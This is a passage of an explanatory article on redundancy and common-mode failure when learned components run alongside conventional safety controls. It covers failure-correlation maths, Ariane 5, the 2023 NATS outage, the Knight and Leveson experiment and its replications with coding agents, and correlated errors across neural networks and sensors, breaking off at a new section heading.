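# Redundancy and common-mode failure when learned systems run alongside conventional controls

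## Why safety-critical systems have two channels, and how both can fail at once

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor, an airliner, a chemical plant or a car's brakes, is one whose malfunction can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Engineers rarely trust such a system to one protective device. They add a second that can do the same job, so that an accident requires both to fail. In a growing number of systems, one of the two is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from a written specification. The other is a conventional control, which is a controller, protection system or physics-based model that engineers designed from explicit rules or equations. The pair protects people only when at least one of them works, so safety depends heavily on whether they tend to fail at the same time. This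 problem and most of its vocabulary predate machine learning.

### A boiler with two pressure trips

In a steam boiler with a gas burner, a controller adjusts the flame to hold the pressure near 10 bar. If the controller fails with the gas full on, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. The designer therefore adds two pressure trips, each of which has its own sensor, switch and valve to cut off the gas at 12 bar.

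Each trip is a channel, a path from sensor to action that can perform the safety function on its own. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, adds that a channel stops being separate where its signal joins those of other channels. If both trips acted on a single gas valve, the boiler would have two channels up to the valve and only one from there on.

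A demand is an occasion when the boiler needs the safety function, here any pressure rise past 12 bar. Demands are rare, and a trip can have an unnoticed fault for years, so engineers rate a trip by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act correctly when a demand arises. Suppose each trip has a pfd of 0.001 and the boiler produces one demand a year. With one trip, the owner should expect a burst about once in a thousand years. With two trips that fail independently, the owner should expect one about once in a million years, since 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.000001. The case for the second trip depends on that multiplication, which is valid only when the failure correlation (a number from -1 to 1 for how far two channels tend to fail on the same demands) is 0.

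A working trip turns off the burner, which puts the boiler into a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without danger. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, describes the usual way of making faults lead to this state, which safety engineers call "de-energize-to-trip". The gas valve needs current to stay open, so a cut wire or a power failure closes it. The boiler goes cold, which is inconvenient but safe. A dangerous failure does not lead to the safe state, as when a sensor sticks at 9 bar while the real pressure passes 13.

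### Faults that a copy covers and faults that it repeats

The second trip protects well against random hardware faults, such as a weakened spring or a cracked solder joint, because these occur at different times in each unit. With tests every few months, the chance that both trips are broken at once is small.

A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, so every copy has it. If a draughtsman writes 21 bar instead of 12, both trips leave the factory with the wrong setting, and both fail to act on the same demand. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, as Carrone points out, and nobody can work out its reliability by adding up the failure rates of parts. Running the same program on a second computer protects against a hardware failure but not against a mistake in the program.

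The wrong setting is an example of a common-cause failure, in which two or more channels fail through one shared cause. An evaluation framework from the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, lists causes other than design mistakes: heat or other stress from outside, faults in supporting systems such as ventilation and electrical supply, security weaknesses, and corrupted data that passes from a faulty channel to a sound one. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures in nuclear plants as rare events that can still significantly affect the availability of safety systems.

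Common-mode failure is narrower than common-cause failure, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. In a common-mode failure, the channels fail in the same way. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, also requires a single event or cause. Carrone leaves out the cause and stresses that the channels produce the same erroneous result. His wording is more useful for two unlike channels, because they can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and an operator who compares them will then see no discrepancy. If an overheated room breaks two pressure sensors so that one reads zero and the other reads full scale, the failure is common-cause, but the operator can see that the readings disagree. If both sensors instead stick at 9 bar, the failure is common-mode and the display looks normal.

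Redundancy means having more channels than the job strictly needs. Diversity means making the channels deliberately different, in sensing, method, data or team, so that they are less likely to fail together. Two identical pressure trips are redundant but not diverse. If the designer replaces one of them with a trip on steam temperature, which rises with the pressure in a boiler, a blocked pressure pipe can no longer disable both. Nuclear regulators call this functional diversity. Both trips will still act too late if the engineers overestimated the strength of the vessel and derived their limits from that estimate. The OECD NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency, says more generally that mistakes in a system's requirements can cause common-cause failures whether or not the system uses software.

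### Ariane 5, flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. Lions (1996), who chaired the inquiry board, described the sequence of events in its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*.

Ariane 5's attitude and movement were measured by an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a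 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value overflowed, the software raised an exception, and the processor shut down.

The standby unit had already stopped for the same reason, one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The active unit's last output included a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer processed this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position.

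The engineers had looked for faults of this type and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one. They did so partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the fault.

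The specification also required the processor to stop on any exception. This rule makes sense for random hardware faults, where a healthy unit can take over from a broken one. Lions traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and observed that in this case it shut down two healthy units. Unlike a boiler, a climbing rocket cannot stop safely, and an inertial unit that has shut down in flight cannot recover its attitude by restarting.

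### The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

Twenty-seven years later, an air traffic system failed in much the same way. NATS, which runs most British air traffic control, uses a computer system to convert incoming flight plans into a form its controllers' equipment can use. The primary and secondary systems are in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they run the same software on the same type of hardware. On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped both systems in about 20 seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned.

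The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it was valid. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had added waypoints to it, as it normally does. The NATS software found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for the exit point, accepting only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software therefore placed the exit from British airspace long before the entry. It raised a critical exception and entered maintenance mode, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and, in the words of NATS, "applied the same logic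 to the flight plan with the same result".

NATS counted six attributes that had to coincide to produce the fault, and the system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering that combination. If each plan counts as a demand, the failure rate is below one in ten million. The secondary system did nothing to lower that rate, because any plan with those attributes that stopped the first system was certain to stop the second.

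NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the secondary system existed mainly to cover hardware failures, the same reasoning as in the Ariane case. The consequences were milder because air traffic control has something like a safe state, in which fewer aircraft take off. NATS reported no safety incidents. The CAA panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million and the number of people affected at over 700,000. Manual entry served as a diverse channel and worked, with staff typing in about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period.

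Different software in the backup would probably have helped in the British case. The design document from NATS covered duplicate waypoints, but the supplier's programmers missed that logic when they wrote the code. A second team working from the same document might well have included it. On Ariane the gap was in the specification, so a second team would have started with the same gap, although it might have protected the conversion out of habit. NATS gave the cost of development, integration and safety assurance as the main obstacle to using different software. It uses diverse software for radio and radar, and knew of no other air traffic provider that uses it for flight plans.

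### What changes when one channel is learned

A neural network that steers a car and a rule-based braking system are a more diverse pair than the two units on Ariane 5. Their methods have little in common, which is much of the reason to combine them. But three properties of learned components make it harder to know how much protection this difference provides.

A learned system's specification is incomplete. Developers use examples because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in all lighting and clothing. By contrast, an engineer can fully specify what a pressure trip must do and test it against that specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that established safeguards against systematic faults are generally incompatible with technology that does not start from a specification. Without one, it is often unclear whether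 a wrong output is a fault or part of the expected error rate. Either way, two copies of the same network share the same errors.

Failures of learned models also cluster in unusual inputs. Conventional software fails this way too, as the six attributes show, but engineers can do more about it. Once NATS's engineers understood the DVL error, they could state the exact conditions that caused it, filter them out and correct the code within three weeks. The National Academies committee notes that a learned model is untrustworthy on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, that this coverage is hard to define for camera or radar data, and that existing methods have difficulty recognising when an input falls outside it. Developers can declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as dry motorways by day, but this does not guarantee that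 the training data cover those conditions. Demands on a safety system are by nature unusual, so the data may include few examples of the situations that matter most.

The committee would like a system to record anything novel it meets, so that engineers can add it to the training data and retrain the component. This is good practice, but retraining changes which inputs the component gets wrong. If a test in March found that the learned and conventional channels failed on different demands, that is evidence about the March version, not necessarily about later ones. By contrast, the owners of the Ariane software left it unchanged for years while the rocket around it changed.

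The committee also compares a 5% error rate, excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards can require of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because one misread picture is seldom a dangerous failure, and a vehicle takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. Still, the committee considers the gap so large that it is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Some of the required reliability therefore has to come from another source, usually a conventional channel.

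### Four ways of pairing the two

The boiler's owner might let a neural network run the burner because it saves gas, and keep a conventional pressure trip that can override it. The trip is a safety monitor, a separate channel that checks a controller and intervenes when it detects a hazard. It can shut the burner down or hand over to a fallback controller, a simpler one used when the main controller is no longer trustworthy. The key measure of a monitor is its coverage, the share of the controller's dangerous failures that it detects and prevents from causing an accident. A trip that measures only pressure doesn't cover failures in which the network lets the boiler run dry.

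A more cautious owner leaves the conventional controller in charge and adds a learned layer. The layer might adjust the target pressure through the day, or correct errors in a physics-based model of the boiler. The harm it can do depends on what limits, if any, the conventional controller places on its corrections. If the layer was trained on the conventional system's output, it may also have learned that system's mistakes.

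In some systems, neither channel has priority. For example, a learned model estimates the pressure from fuel flow and temperature, a set of equations estimates it from other readings, and the system averages the two or puts them to a vote. Common-mode failure is especially harmful here because two wrong estimates that agree appear to confirm each other.

The last arrangement is the parallel run, in which the learned system operates beside the existing one on the same live inputs, usually without authority to act. Without that authority, its mistakes cannot burst the boiler, and engineers can compare its decisions with the conventional controller's before they consider giving it control. However, most of the comparison covers ordinary operation. If a boiler has one demand a year, meaning one event that requires the safety function to act, twelve months of comparison include about one such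 event.

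## How correlated failures limit the gain from a second channel

The boiler's second pressure trip makes bursts a thousand times rarer only if the two trips fail independently. Even a slight positive correlation between their failures cancels most of that improvement. Failures can be correlated even when separate teams build the channels without any contact, and the usual explanation for this suggests when two different kinds of channel might do better.

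### The correlation formula

Consider a pair in which either channel can prevent the accident, so that the pair fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. If their pfds are p₁ and p₂ and they fail independently, the joint pfd is p₁ × p₂. Statisticians call any excess over that product the covariance of the two failures. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the failure correlation r. Rearranged, this becomes:

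joint pfd = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both channels have the same small pfd p, then 1 − p is so close to 1 that it drops out:

joint pfd ≈ r × p + p²

Suppose each channel fails on a given demand with probability p = 0.0001. If the channels are independent, both fail on one demand in a hundred million (p²). If their failures have a correlation of r = 0.01, which most statisticians would dismiss as negligible, the r × p term adds 0.000001, so both fail on about one demand in a million, or about a hundred times as often.

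Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second channel fails when the first has failed, which is roughly r + p. With r = 0.01, the second channel misses at least about one in a hundred of the first channel's failures, however reliable each channel is by itself. Adding it therefore improves safety by a factor of at most about 1/r. If both channels become ten times more reliable and r stays the same, the pair becomes about ten times more reliable, instead of the hundred times expected if failures were independent.

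Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated how correlated failures affect the testing of automated cars. On their most favourable assumptions, a developer needs 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. With two independent subsystems, 52 million frames would be enough. If the subsystems' failures have a correlation of r = 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion, and the correlations they measured between neural networks were at least ten times higher.

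The developer would also have to prove that r is low. To get the full benefit of the second channel, r must be about as small as p, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating this takes roughly as much data as testing the whole pair directly. Two channels that each have a pfd of 0.0001 would need hundreds of millions of demands. Testing the channels separately therefore reduces the testing needed only if the developer already has other grounds to believe they are independent.

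The correlation r is easy to misread when one channel is much weaker than the other. Suppose a learned component has a pfd of 0.01 and a conventional trip has a pfd of 0.0001. The pair cannot fail more often than the trip, so the joint pfd is at most 0.0001. Even at that maximum, r is only about 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 would be a mild problem for two equal channels, but here it means that the learned component fails on every demand on which the trip fails.

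### The beta-factor model

For hardware, engineers often use a simpler description called the beta-factor model. It divides each channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both channels at once, and the rest strike each channel independently. The pair then has:

joint pfd ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If each of the boiler's trips has a pfd of 0.001 and β is 0.05, shared causes contribute 0.00005 to the probability that both trips fail on a demand, and independent failures contribute about 0.0000009. With one demand a year, the owner should expect a burst about once in 20,000 years, instead of once in a million if all failures were independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes, so better springs and switches will hardly help unless they also make those causes rarer.

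For two identical channels with a small pfd, β and r are almost equal. In practice, engineers estimate β from failure records of similar equipment or from checklists about matters such as physical separation, whereas they calculate r from test results.

The model suits identical channels better than different ones. Two copies of one program, as in the Ariane 5 inertial units, have a β of 1 for faults in the program. But β is a fraction of a single failure probability p that applies to both channels, and a neural network that fails once in a hundred demands has a different p from a trip that fails once in ten thousand. The model also doesn't explain why two different programs that share no parts would fail together.

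### Inputs that are hard for every developer

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a reason for correlated failures. Their model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that developers might have written for the job.

The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the fraction of those possible programs that would fail on it. A plain case that every programmer handles has a difficulty near 0, and an awkward boundary case might have a difficulty of 0.1.

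Suppose two teams each write a program, with no contact between them. On a given input x, each program fails with chance θ(x). Because the teams worked separately, the two failures are independent on that input, so both programs fail with chance θ(x) × θ(x).

In service, though, nobody knows which input will come next. The pfd of one program is the average of θ(x) over all the inputs that occur in use, and the joint pfd is the average of θ(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

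joint pfd = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance in difficulty is positive and the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. This happens even if the teams never talk, share code or misread the specification in the same way. When one program fails, the current input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail as well.

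Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the other 99% have a difficulty of 0.00001. The pfd of one program is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.00101. Multiplying two such pfds gives about one in a million. The true joint pfd is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in ten thousand, plus a negligible amount from the easy inputs. This is about 100 times the product. The second program reduces failures by only a factor of about ten because nearly every failure of the first program happens on a hard input, where the second fails one time in ten.

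The same reasoning applies to equipment that wears or drifts. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on a model by Hughes in which a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment. Two pressure switches that become unreliable in heat will tend to fail together when the boiler room is hot, even if they have separate power supplies and different manufacturers.

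### Different methods with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped that assumption. They describe a development method as a series of decisions, such as which language, algorithm or test procedure to use, and let the two channels come from different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and the joint pfd is the average of their product:

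joint pfd = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two channels then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers call the deliberate choice of different methods forced diversity.

If the channels' hard regions instead do not overlap, with each still covering 1% of inputs, the joint failure chance in either region is 0.1 × 0.00001. The joint pfd is then about 0.00000002, or one in fifty million. This is about 50 times better than if the channels failed independently and 5,000 times better than if they shared a hard region, although every channel in these examples has the same pfd of about 0.00101.

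| How the two hard regions lie | Joint pfd | Compared with independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Same 1% of inputs | 0.0001 | about 100 times worse |
| One tenth of each region in common | 0.00001 | about 10 times worse |
| No inputs in common | 0.00000002 | about 50 times better |

In the middle row, the two methods share only a tenth of their hard inputs, but the pair still fails ten times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In this example, the pair's failure rate matches the rate expected under independence only if the overlap is about 1% of each hard region.

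Littlewood and Miller's result supports pairing a learned component with a conventional control, because their developers share few decisions. Littlewood and Miller also show that diverse decisions make diverse behaviour likely, but this does not give engineers a number to put into a safety case. Nobody can observe the two difficulty functions directly, and some inputs, such as those from a failed sensor, may be hard for any method. Both models also assume that the teams work independently once they have chosen their methods. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the models to projects where the teams do not work independently. If one channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults, engineers can use another kind of bound that does not need the difficulty functions.

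### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The theory predicts that failures will be correlated, but not how strongly in real programs. Knight and Leveson measured the correlation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They were testing the independence assumption behind N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the output.

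Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests so that the testing would not filter out faults the programs had in common. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a reference program, which had already run on several million cases.

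The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, a difference of a hundred standard deviations, which chance cannot explain.

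The published counts for pairs of programs from different universities show how uneven the correlation was:

- Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times and version 20, from Irvine, 936 times. Independence predicts two joint failures and there were 325, which gives a correlation of about 0.22.
- Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on every one of those inputs. The correlation is only 0.59, because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs, but as a backup for version 8 it was worthless.
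- Version 6, also from Virginia, failed 1,149 times and had just three failures in common with version 20, where independence predicts one.

An average correlation for a whole population of programs therefore says little about the particular two that an engineer has installed.

Many of the shared mistakes were in the geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The students later gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some inputs are hard for everyone.

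Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem. They said it might or might not hold for others, and that N-version programming could still be worth using if designers did not assume independence when calculating its reliability. In their later figures, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004, about 18 times better than a single version. If the programs had failed independently, the rate calculated from their individual failure counts would have been about one in a million, some 600 times better than a single version.

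### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis called the work a casual classroom exercise and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments for which failure rates existed, and that all of these experiments had also used students. They explained that the 200 test cases were an entry check for the experiment, and that the students had already tested the programs themselves.

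Avizienis and Lyu also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. The reply seems stronger to me than the objection, because much of the extra length in their specification prescribed algorithms, variables and intermediate results, which leaves programmers less room to differ.

Joseph thought that only similar wrong answers should count as a system failure, because the voter can detect the disagreement when two of three versions are wrong in different ways. This distinction would matter a great deal in a boiler, because the owner can shut it down whenever the channels disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that N-version systems are meant to keep a service running, and that giving no answer is also a failure. Their findings also stayed the same when each of the 241 results was voted on separately, as another critical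 paper had suggested.

The most important claim was that a later experiment by Avizienis's group had contradicted Knight and Leveson's result. The group found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed from six versions before acceptance, but it published no failure rates and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, never tested for independence. Counting identical faults is a poor substitute for that test. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, yet this made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs also sometimes made both fail on the same inputs.

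A NASA-led group that included Kelly then ran the missing test on 20 programs with 921,000 inputs. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, who cite it. The critics were right that nobody had tried the experiment with professional teams under industrial discipline, but they had no data showing that the outcome would differ.

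### Replications with AI-written programs

Such experiments were rare because 27 programmers are expensive. Language models have removed most of that cost, but the programs they write may still fail in correlated ways. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) recalls that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights, and suspects that several language models may have a similar weakness.

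In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these 48, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

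The main mistake was in how programs handled two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them. Using a different programming language did not remove the error. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

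Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. I find this less impressive than it sounds, because one bad program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average is about 173. The worst groups of three all failed 419 times, which is consistent with a shared mistake that voting cannot correct when two of the three programs make it. Voting did protect against the one bad program, and that has some value when nobody knows in advance which program is bad.

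It is less clear how much of the correlation came from the specification. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in it, though the circle mistake looks to me more like poor geometry than a misunderstanding of the text. Knight and Leveson thought none of their common faults came from the specification. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post about the replication, says people often suspect the shared specification, but its author knows of no published study of the question.

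To avoid depending on a single problem, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did, and their joint failures exceeded the chance rate by a larger margin. This pattern would be expected if hard inputs cause the correlation, and it is a concern in safety work, where demands tend to be unusual inputs.

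Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. Nogueira and colleagues calculate that this is 44% of the gain the programs would have produced had they failed independently. That figure was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Using different models helped far more than changing the language, and changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. The study left out the largest models of its time, so its percentages may not hold for newer models.

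None of the combinations beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A combination can do worse than its best member because a majority vote lets two wrong programs overrule a right one. A pair of safety channels does not have this weakness if either can act alone. Two pressure trips stop the burner at least as reliably as the better one would by itself, but they cause more false alarms.

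## How often learned models make the same mistakes

A developer who does not fully trust one neural network could add a second. In this approach, called N-version machine learning, several learned models, or one model given several views of the same scene, do the same job, and the system combines their outputs. It is most appealing for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where nobody can write the specification that a conventional channel needs. In practice, two learned models share many of their mistakes, though some differences between the models reduce this overlap far more than others.

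### Two networks looking at the same image

Gottschalk and colleagues measured failure correlations between pairs of small image classifiers. They used tiny images from two public collections, taking handwritten letters from EMNIST and colour pictures of animals and machines from CIFAR-10. They varied whether the two networks learned from the same images or from separate halves of the collection, whether they had the same number of layers, and whether they drew their random starting weights in the same way. They trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

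Only the training data made a noticeable difference. Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved the correlation by 0.01 at most. The rates at which both networks are wrong follow from the average accuracies and the correlation formula:

| Images | Training data | Failure correlation | One network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 8.9% | about 6.5% |
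| Letters | Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 10.3% | about 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 0.73 to 0.74 | 27.8% | about 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 0.65 to 0.66 | 33.8% | about 26% |

Even with separate training data, each network misread roughly 62% of the letters that the other misread, compared with about 10% if they had failed independently. More discouragingly, the last column shows that separate data did not make the networks fail together less often. It lowered the correlation, but the individual networks were also less accurate, although each had the same number of training images. The two effects cancelled out on letters, and on CIFAR-10 the pair with the lower correlation failed together more often.

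Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how confident the two networks were. Among the images classified most confidently, the correlation was close to 1.0, so the networks' few mistakes were nearly always on the same images. Among those classified least confidently, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Wrong labels in the test set could produce this pattern, because two networks that correctly recognise a mislabelled "g" will both be counted as wrong. Whatever the cause, agreement between two confident networks did not protect against these errors.

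### Larger differences in design

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested a larger change of architecture than adding one layer to a small network. They compared two kinds of network for reading handwritten digits: fully connected networks, which treat an image as a plain list of pixels, and convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns.

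Two nearly identical fully connected networks gave the same wrong digit on 1.12% of images. When a convolutional network replaced one of them, the figure dropped to about 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from the convolutional network's accuracy, since it was wrong on fewer than 0.5% of images. Of the convolutional network's mistakes, the fully connected network repeated 40% to 56%, and another convolutional network repeated 43% to 64%. These ranges overlap heavily, so the change of design helped only a little, if at all, and shared errors remained far above the level expected by chance.

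Object detectors, which have to find and locate things in a picture as well as name them, seem to benefit more. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, drove a simulated car with five forward-facing cameras and ran seven detectors on the images. For each combination they calculated the average share of objects that every detector got wrong, counting both missed objects and false alarms:

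- A single detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4%.
- Adding another version from the same YOLO family reduced the shared errors to about 15%.
- Adding RT-DETR, a detector with a different architecture, reduced them to 9.6%.
- Running YOLOv8n on all five cameras, with no second model, gave 9.7%.

This result seems to contradict Gottschalk and colleagues, but the detectors differed from each other much more than two small classifiers with two and three layers. The measure also favours diverse pairs. If the second detector raises false alarms that the first does not, these are added to the total number of objects and counted as errors that the pair can correct. The pair with the fewest shared errors, FCOS and SSD, scored lower than FCOS alone on mean average precision, a standard score that penalises both misses and false alarms. This was true whether the system kept every detection or only those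 on which both detectors agreed. The best of the 21 pairs scored 0.591, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector, RetinaNet.

For emergency braking, a designer might accept the extra false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. But the rate of shared errors is only the lowest error rate a pair could achieve, and reaching it would require a rule that always picks the correct detector when the two disagree.

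### Training networks to fail on different inputs

If networks do not become independent by themselves, a developer can try to train them to be. When one network misclassified an image during training, Gottschalk and colleagues penalised the other for leaning towards the same wrong answer. A weight controlled how much this penalty counted compared with ordinary accuracy.

A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' pooled answer from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A very heavy penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. With five networks and a heavy penalty, one stayed at 91% while the worst dropped to 39%. A different penalty produced negative correlations but improved the group less than the first penalty did.

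These results arise because two networks that are both right on the easy letters can differ only on the hard ones, and neither has any extra information about those. The easiest way for them to stop failing together is for one to fail on a different letter that it would otherwise have read correctly. This reduces the correlation between their errors without making the pair safer.

### Giving each network a different sensor

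A second sensor can supply information that a second network alone cannot. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated multiple sensors using three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. They made a flat picture of each digit from five fixed angles and trained one network per angle. The average correlation was about 0.24, far lower than for networks that saw the same picture, and the training penalty no longer helped.

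The five networks were each right on 70% to 82% of the digits, and all five failed on about 3%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have failed on about 0.1%.

Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the findings do not directly apply to physically different sensors such as cameras and radar. Five views of one digital object share everything except the viewing angle. The study's error rates are thousands of times higher than would be acceptable for a safety function, and a correlation measured at one error rate may not hold at another.

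Real sensors give a similar picture. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, took 187,544 labelled objects from recorded drives. They checked whether a camera-based detector found each one, and whether a detector based on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, found it. Both detectors were learned models. Their published counts allow the failure correlation to be calculated:

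| Distance from car | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Within 10 metres, where a miss leaves the least time to brake, the camera reduced the LiDAR detector's misses by a factor of three. If the two had failed independently, the factor would have been more than five. Over all distances, the correlation between their misses is about 0.40. Distance accounts for part of this correlation because far objects are hard for both sensors, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs would predict.

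The miss rates are high because the test was strict. A detection counted only if its outline, seen from above, overlapped the true one enough, and many of the objects were far away. A car can brake for a pedestrian even if it has the pedestrian's position slightly wrong. The correlations also depend on which detectors are paired. Still, every distance band shows more joint misses than would be expected by chance, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that this kind of redundancy can fail completely when a fault, such as a frozen frame, corrupts the data before the system combines them.

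### Hundreds of language models

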